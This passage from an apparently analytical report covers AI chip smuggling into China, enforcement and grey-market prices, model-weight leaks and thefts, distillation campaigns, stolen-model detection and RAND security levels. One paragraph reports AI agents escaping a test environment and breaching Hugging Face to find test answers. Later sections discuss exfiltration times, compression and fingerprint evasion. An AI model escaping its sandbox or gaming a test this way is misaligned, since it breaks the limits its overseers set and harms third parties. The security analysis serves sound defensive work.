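Other kinds of evidence are less useful for estimating the total. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5% of the value of Super Micro's alleged sales to Company-1. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes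 had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so it would miss servers that smugglers declared as something else. Its findings confirm that chips arrive by these routes but can't show how many.

### Whether the arrests reduced smuggling

An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent". By 2025 the estimates were in the hundreds of thousands of chips, so enforcement did not stop the trade from growing. It may still have deterred some smugglers and slowed that growth.

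Between 2024 and 2025, Chinese demand for computing also grew and Nvidia's Blackwell chips came onto the market. In April 2025 the United States stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and buyers who lost that supply had more reason to turn to smugglers. In the next three months they bought $1 billion worth of smuggled chips, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

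The series also ends too early to show the effect of American prosecutions. Prosecutors brought their first chip cases in August 2025 and the Super Micro case in March 2026, three months after the last period in the estimate. The quarterly figures would not show a fall in smuggling after the August arrests, because Epoch AI produced them by dividing annual totals according to assumptions, such as that smuggling in 2024 lagged Nvidia's production by one quarter.

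More enforcement can raise the estimate. The diversion part of the estimate divides known cases by an assumed detection rate. If prosecutors uncover twice as much smuggling and the assumed rate stays at 25 per cent, the estimated total doubles, even if the real total has fallen. Anyone who updates these figures for 2026, after a year of arrests, will have to raise the detection rate, and there is no good way to know by how much.

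The detection rate is also a poor guide to the risk a smuggler faces. American criminal charges cover about half of the volume on the list, and nearly all of that half is Super Micro's. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light and half of that leads to charges, the chance of charges is about 13 per cent for an average chip, and the loss from being caught would have to be almost seven times the gain to deter smuggling. But most of that 13 per cent comes from one very large case, so someone who sells fifty servers a year may run a much smaller risk.

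### What buyers pay for a smuggled server

Prices give a faster signal than estimates of volume. If enforcement makes smuggling riskier or cuts off supply, buyers in China should pay more than buyers elsewhere. The table tracks the reported price of a server with eight B300 chips.

| Date | Price in China (yuan) | Enforcement around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million | First American chip cases |
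| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million | Super Micro charges in March |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million | First reported prison sentence |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million | Taiwan charges nine people |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million | Arrest of Greg Lui |
| Early December 2026 | About 22 million | Remote-access rule of November |

Reuters reported the figures of 4 million and 7 million, and the Financial Times reported the figure for June. 财经杂志 gave the September and October prices and the lower end of the April range. The last figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

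The arrests of 2025 don't seem to have made smuggling much more expensive. In July, before the arrests, a distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of the Financial Times investigation, compared the market to a seafood market and said there was no shortage. Two large deals on the Epoch AI list were priced at about 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price. In late 2025, after the first arrests, a B300 server cost about $589,000 in China and $400,000 to $550,000 in the United States, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.5. The comparison is rough because these are different products.

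The Super Micro case is a more plausible cause of the price rise. Four industry sources told Reuters that prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose sharply once the crackdown put the grey market under pressure, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The timing fits, and the single alleged scheme had supplied a large part of the market, so removing it would reduce supply even if it deterred nobody else.

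But demand was also rising, and lawful supply was delayed. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that American suppliers could have sold China up to a million chips under the January 2026 licensing policy. The Commerce Department approved sales of almost 580,000, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. If these were H200s, which have about the computing speed of an H100, the approvals came close to the median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. But Chinese customs held up the approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that the first small lawful shipments arrived only in September. Beijing therefore caused some of the price rise that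 traders blamed on Washington.

The largest price increase, from 8 million to more than 15 million yuan, came between June and September, when American prosecutors announced no case as large as Super Micro. Prices alone don't show whether the effects of the crackdown took months to pass through the supply chain or whether demand and Chinese policy mattered more.

They are also asking prices in an unreliable market. On 8 September one contract offered a B300 server for 10.3 million yuan with delivery in four to eight weeks, while a server available at once cost over 15 million that month. Buyers paid so much more for immediate delivery partly because sellers often broke contracts. A middleman told 财经杂志 that a server sold in advance for 7 million yuan might be worth 13 million when it arrived. Even after paying a 30 per cent penalty, the owner would make almost 4 million more by selling it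 to someone else. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warned that many online sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

### Risk or profit

By December 2026 the server cost about $3 million in China. American prices ranged from about $550,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the source and the hardware, so the Chinese price was 2.5 to 5.5 times as high. The premium is an upper limit on the cost that enforcement adds. If many smugglers compete, the price in China should settle near the server's price abroad plus the cost of moving it and the average loss from seizures and penalties. If only a few people can get servers out, they can charge more, and the premium also includes their extra profit.

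Some evidence suggests that much of the premium is profit. One broker asked for about $5,000 per server, a fraction of one per cent of its price, which is very little compensation for legal risk. A trader claimed that people in the business earned around $15 million a month. Neither is strong evidence, since the broker never closed a deal and the trader was anonymous. But so few smugglers have gone to prison that risk alone would hardly explain a price 2.5 to 5.5 times the American one.

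A high premium makes the trade more attractive to anyone who can still obtain a server. Even with the American prices that produce the smallest increase ($400,000 in late 2025 and $1.2 million a year later), the margin on one server rose from about $190,000 to $1.8 million, more than nine times as much. By the inequality from Becker's model, a penalty that was just large enough to deter in 2025 would have to rise by the same factor if the chance of punishment had stayed the same. CNAS had already calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals, compared with BIS's export enforcement budget of $55 million a year.

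A crackdown can therefore reduce the number of chips that get through while increasing the reward for the next smuggler. Whether the reduction lasts depends on how hard it is to open a new route. After Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, one trader expected supplies to run out within two or three months. But a seller in Shenzhen's electronics market could quote a Washington Post reporter a price after a few calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

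### Renting abroad, older chips and Chinese chips

The estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. They do not count chips that a Chinese company rented elsewhere, such as a thousand B300s in Johor, so smuggling can fall while Chinese companies use just as many American chips. National Law Review describes this happening in the mid-2020s, when the newest chips were off limits to companies in China, and South-East Asian countries rose into the top ten importers. Renting appeared to be lawful, so most companies had no reason to smuggle chips if rented ones met their needs.

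Cheap rental may also explain why smuggled servers carried such a small premium in late 2025. Nobody would pay several times the American price for a server if they could rent the same model in Malaysia for about the American rate. At US rental prices in late November 2026, $3 million would pay for eight B300s running continuously for about six years, according to Freedom Bunker. Buyers willing to pay that much for a server must have few places left to rent or need the machine in China, perhaps because their data can't leave the country.

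Freedom Bunker attributes the high prices partly to the November rule on remote access. The rule can explain only the last part of the increase, because the price had already passed 17 million yuan five weeks before the rule was announced. The rule may have a larger effect on smuggling in future. Data centres in South-East Asia that can no longer serve Chinese customers are selling equipment, and *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s came up for resale within days. A glut outside China and a shortage inside it favour smugglers. The new licence requirement also applies to transfers within the five added countries, as Morrison Foerster explain, so BIS can legally control these sales. But many of the sellers are in a hurry, and BIS has very few officers to check the buyers.

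The crackdown also seems to have changed how companies in China hold chips. Reuters' sources said in April that many technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. This is a form of deterrence, but the servers can end up with a smaller company that rents them out. Renting computing power inside China used to be cheaper than in the United States and now often costs as much or more, according to Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*. This suggests that supply has tightened for renters too.

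Other buyers have settled for weaker hardware. The price of servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in the six months to June 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, according to Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Large Chinese companies are also moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. This shift is partly a success for export controls, because a buyer who replaces a B300 with several A100s gets less computing power for the money. Switching to Huawei puts the buyer at a disadvantage now but gives Huawei revenue to improve its next chip.

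### Do the controls work despite smuggling?

Grunewald considers smuggling a serious problem but thinks the controls remain effective overall. He and Fist wrote that smuggling "significantly undermines" American policy, yet their median estimate was that smuggled chips provided only 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024. They recommended a larger budget for BIS, rewards for informants and technical checks on where chips are.

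The later figures support this view less well. A median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would mean that smuggling added more than half to the roughly 1.2 million China obtained through lawful imports and its own production. At the top of the range, smuggling supplied more than all lawful sources combined. Even so, the implied total for China is about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power. How much China would have bought without controls is unknown, but its companies' willingness to pay several times the American price suggests that it would have bought much more.

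Others call the controls porous. C4ADS described China's ability to obtain restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive", and a consultant in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that if he wanted to start an AI company, he would go to the electronics market and make a deal. The same report described an American government divided over enforcement, with the treasury secretary accusing the commerce secretary of ignoring leaks to China. Sellers are easy to find in Shenzhen partly because Chinese law does not forbid the sale. But a company training a leading model needs thousands of B300s, which would be hard to buy in a market where a single server costs 22 million yuan and takes weeks to arrive.

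A third group thinks the controls are counterproductive because they push China to build its own industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China has enough clean energy to make do with a larger number of less efficient chips, according to Semafor, which also reported that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei's chips. Nvidia disputes the scale of smuggling and says that Chinese buyers have alternatives. Its commercial interest in looser controls doesn't make it wrong, but its claim about alternatives is hard to reconcile with the prices, since buyers would be unlikely to pay $3 million for a server if they could get a comparable Chinese one for much less.

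The price, however, reflects only the buyers who still insist on Nvidia. If most companies have moved to Huawei and a few hundred are bidding for a small number of smuggled servers, the price will be very high even though most buyers have found an alternative. Companies also have reasons to move besides American enforcement, because Beijing has been urging them to buy Chinese chips and has blocked imports that Washington was prepared to allow. A fall in smuggling in 2027 could therefore come from better Chinese chips or stricter Chinese customs checks, even if smugglers were no more afraid of arrest than before.

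## Recorded leaks and thefts of model weights

Copied model weights leave far fewer public traces than smuggled chips, which turn up in price lists, loan files and warranty databases. The known cases of copied weights are few enough to go through one by one.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at universities, government agencies and charities. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, and Meta approved them case by case. A week later somebody posted a torrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Because it was a torrent, no central site held the weights. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which fill 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and take about 17 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

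Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests. One notice, quoted by Vice, called a copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and the page hosting it went offline. The notices made the file harder to find, but the torrents stayed up. CyberScoop found several of them soon after the leak, along with a request on Meta's own GitHub page that the company add the torrent link.

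Meta did not deny the leak. According to Boughedda, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that Meta still wanted to share models with researchers. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu, which early testers found as good as Mixtral, the best model that the French company Mistral had released openly. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to The Decoder. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each number in fewer bits to save space, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy. Mensch apparently did not demand the model's removal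 and only suggested on the download page that the poster might credit Mistral.

Neither model was the most capable of its time, and neither leak required a break-in. No charges against either leaker are publicly known. The cases show how fast weights spread once they are released, but they can't show whether a credible threat of prison would have stopped the leakers.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

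As of December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but intruders have taken weaker models. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells an image generator, announced that somebody had broken into its code repositories, and the company's model files soon circulated as a torrent.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that frontier weights are safe, because a company has to notice a theft and then choose to disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on the company's internal forum. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. The newspaper reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

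A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five companies have each held frontier weights for four years, a total of 20 company-years, and that every theft becomes public. With no reported thefts, the yearly risk per company could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level (because 0.86 to the twentieth power is about 0.05). If only one theft in four becomes public, the upper limit rises to 56 per cent. The true risk may be far lower than these limits.

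AI agents carried out the most serious recent intrusion near stored weights. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach its production database, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found its supply chain intact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). Neither account mentions stolen weights. Most models on Hugging Face are public, but customers also keep private ones there.

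Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, so fear of punishment could have prevented it only by making OpenAI run its tests more carefully.

Human intruders now also work quickly with AI tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, intruders took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, as much as the weights of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Large AI developers, however, probably guard their weights better than these victims guarded customer records.

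### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is the best-known person to face prison for stealing AI secrets, but he did not take model weights. The files he took described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. According to the indictment of March 2024, he pasted text into a notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. This method would not work for a terabyte of weights.

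Meanwhile a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and he founded his own company, Zhisuan. While Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it seem that he was in the office. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload, but Ding assured its investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. At the end of that month, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, Google discovered the main series of uploads, 19 months after the first one.

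In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme only later in 2023. An employee who copies trade secrets before looking for a state sponsor may therefore avoid conviction on the heavier charge.

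On 1 September 2026 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The prison term exceeds the standard range of zero to six months, but the maximum for each theft count is ten years. Ding is appealing. In October, more than three years after the main uploads ended, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at five.

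An earlier case also ended leniently. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project before he left in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

### Distillation at industrial scale

Chinese developers can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, and the American companies that sell access can see part of this copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. In June it told American senators about a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges by people linked to Alibaba, according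 to Lawfare. In a September report, it raised the figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million, according to ThePrint.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, as reported in June | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
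| Alibaba, as reported in September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The campaigns targeted coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material, and to grade other answers against criteria. A single request looks harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, in some cases with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It linked the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

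Banning accounts did not stop the copying. The companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each banned account with a new one. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a different reseller platform, used by biology researchers, and worked with partners to take down its relay network, but the operator was back within days.

The Alibaba figures support the same conclusion. The June letter implies an average of 640,000 exchanges a day, and traffic later peaked at almost 3 million a day. Even if the September total includes every exchange in the letter, it adds more than 120 million. Some of these may be older traffic that Anthropic had not yet linked to Alibaba.

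Anthropic then made copying harder for every account. It restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, added an automatic filter that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and began charging for some blocked requests, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. This is much better than bans had achieved, but the figure comes from the company's own evaluations, and Anthropic does not know how long the protection will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Cutting a campaign of 151 million exchanges by 90 per cent would still leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together.

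Some of the copying may have shifted from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK) relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that the two companies turned to OpenAI's flagship model after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published records confirming this. OpenAI did announce on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, with related activity across more than 15,000 users, and it linked a core group to Moonshot. Distillers can also buy other customers' conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct attacks.

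None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic also lobbies for tighter export controls, so their claims would be much stronger if independent investigators could examine the account records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies issued their own advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese firms.

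Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the companies' strongest complaint is often breach of contract. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft.

Quick detection helps more against distillation than against the theft of weights. Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. At 640,000 exchanges a day, a distiller would have collected about 53,000 by then, a tiny part of what Alibaba allegedly wanted. In the same two hours, a thief copying a one-terabyte file at one gigabit per second would have almost all of it.

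### Recognising a stolen model

If a thief runs stolen weights in public, the owner may be able to recognise them. The owner can use three kinds of evidence, each requiring a different degree of access to the suspect model.

The most direct way to identify a copied model is to compare its weights with the original's. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should not share detailed patterns in their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested all 210 pairs among 21 openly available models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin, even when one model had been trained much further. The owner needs the suspect's weights to run such a test, so a court would have to order their release unless the thief had published them. A match may also have an innocent explanation. For example, Miqu's weights resemble Llama 2's because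 Mistral lawfully built Miqu from Llama 2.

If the owner can only send questions to the suspect model, it can compare the answers with its own model's. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried this on more than 600 models. Their test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another, and 90 to 95 per cent of those it flagged were derived. Up to one accusation in ten was therefore wrong, so a positive result might justify a search but not a conviction. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

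A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. If a suspect service gives the expected answers to several such questions, coincidence is very unlikely. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. Many of the secret questions look unlike ordinary requests, for example, so whoever runs the model can spot them and change the answer. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to catch a careless leaker than a thief who knows how to evade them.

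None of these methods reliably proves distillation. A distilled model has its own weights, and similar answers can come from similar training data or from AI-written text on the web. A thief could therefore use stolen weights only in private, to generate training data for a new model. Nobody would see unusual traffic, because the thief would be running the stolen model on its own chips, and comparing the new model's weights with the stolen ones would not reveal the theft.

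Openly released weights raise none of these questions, because the owner has already allowed people to copy them. Someone who downloads Llama 2 may still break its licence, but enforcement can't keep the file from spreading and isn't meant to. Open release also limits what punishment can achieve against distillation, because sanctions on a company that openly releases a distilled model won't remove the copies others have downloaded.

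### Which copiers punishment can deter

Employees are probably the easiest to deter, mainly because they lose more than their freedom if they are caught. Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $2 million for a model's weights, and being caught would cost the engineer $10 million in future earnings, legal fees and time in prison. Even if the engineer could keep the money, the expected loss would exceed the payment once the chance of being caught rose above 20 per cent. Ding lost much more from his conviction and the end of his career at Google than from his short sentence. But Google missed a year of his uploads, so an employee could still expect to get away with theft. An employee who has already decided to leave the country for good also has much less to lose.

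A company that wants to sell a stolen model openly must advertise it to the people most likely to recognise it. It also has customers, investors and suppliers who may leave if the accusation is convincing. The threat of sanctions can therefore deter it, but only until the government imposes them. BIS put Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Zhipu did not immediately reply. If the accusation is true, Zhipu had little left to fear from the Entity List because it was already on it. A suspended penalty like ZTE's would have given it more reason not to distil Claude.

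Criminal groups are harder to reach because they hide their identities and often live where American police can't arrest them. Anthropic's September report describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters group stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim paid. This threat would be powerful if the stolen data were model weights, because publication can't be reversed. A group has much less reason to steal from a developer known never to pay, but it might still publish the weights to frighten its next victim, or sell them to a government.

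A state that steals weights for its intelligence service or armed forces can keep the model secret, so the owner may never find a copy to test. The same Anthropic report describes a hacker, probably working for Russia, who stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Indictments and sanctions may embarrass a government, but it keeps what was stolen, and the threat of another indictment is unlikely to outweigh the value of a frontier model.

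## Audits and continuous safeguards for model weights

If the threat of punishment doesn't deter a thief, the security of model weights depends on the people and computers that hold them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains what protecting weights would take. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force.

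### RAND's five security levels

The researchers divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for stopping each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Not specified |
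| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computing | 4 |
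| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The levels are expert judgements, not measurements. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also warned that strong security in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, good encryption achieves little if there is a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights.

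The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has since tried to turn the top level, SL5, into engineering requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because they take years to prepare. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and their involvement doesn't show that either company has built any of it.

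### How secure developers are now

The public evidence consists mostly of company statements, outsiders' estimates and press reports of unpublished reviews. Anthropic (2026), for example, says that in October 2024 it intended to require several people's approval for access to weights, centralise its security logs, plant fake weights as bait and hire outside teams to attack its systems. It wrote that many of these measures were already in place, but it called the plans non-binding and withheld the details.

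Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the stricter standard that the company put into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop insiders. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

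Outsiders' estimates have mostly been close to SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers broadly at SL3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case illustrates how outsiders can gain access through a developer's suppliers.

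On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3 security level. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

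That objection is fair about the exact level. RAND's scale has no scoring rule, and someone outside the company can't see how its engineers get access to the weights. But Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than a rating from an unnamed source. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it comes from the newspaper's sources and Rosen.

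### Fewer people, and two for each decision

The simplest continuous safeguard is to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Suppose each employee with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. Cutting the number of such employees from 50 to ten would lower the chance that at least one tries from about 22 per cent to about 5 per cent. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

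Requiring two people to approve each access reduces the risk much further, since one dishonest employee can no longer copy the weights alone. Ten people form 45 pairs, so if employees turn dishonest independently of each other, the chance that any pair is dishonest in the same year is about 0.1 per cent (45 × 0.005²). That figure is far too optimistic, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit both people, a thief could use one employee's stolen account, or a busy colleague could approve a request without reading it. Anthropic's plans address some of these risks by also requiring a written justification and a physical security key, and by limiting how long access lasts.

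Most researchers can question a model, train it further or study how it works through software that returns results but not weights. Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that handles weights directly into a "weight enclave", a separate network inside a single building that runs only tested and signed code. Other research would take place outside it. The enclave's restrictions apply to machines as well as people, which matters as AI agents do more of the programming. The draft mentions that models might try to copy themselves out, but it does not yet include measures designed specifically for that threat.

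Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the server can't read them. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a valuable next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. The memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the server, and the manufacturers' security claims do not cover an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware.

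Logs of who used the weights and when can deter employees, who know the records will identify them, but only if somebody reads them. Google found Linwei Ding's main series of uploads 19 months after it began. An alert can stop a copy in progress only if it reaches a security team within minutes. RAND therefore also recommends, at SL4, a mandatory delay that gives reviewers time to examine sensitive actions.

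### Limiting outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data limits theft even if every other safeguard fails and nobody notices the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief can't send out more than that. The developer can enforce the cap in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that much takes about two hours at one gigabit a second, as in the earlier example, but about 93 days at one megabit a second. The slower connection gives the defenders more time to notice. If they have a 2 per cent chance of detecting the intruder each day, they have an 85 per cent chance of doing so within 93 days.

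Compression reduces this margin considerably. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief willing to do some extra training afterwards to repair the damage could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability. These factors are relative to weights stored at two bytes per parameter, which is two terabytes for this model.

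| Data the thief has to send | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of detection at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (one byte per parameter) | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 85% |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller than two terabytes) | 17 minutes | 12 days | 21% |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | Under 3 minutes | 2 days | 4% |

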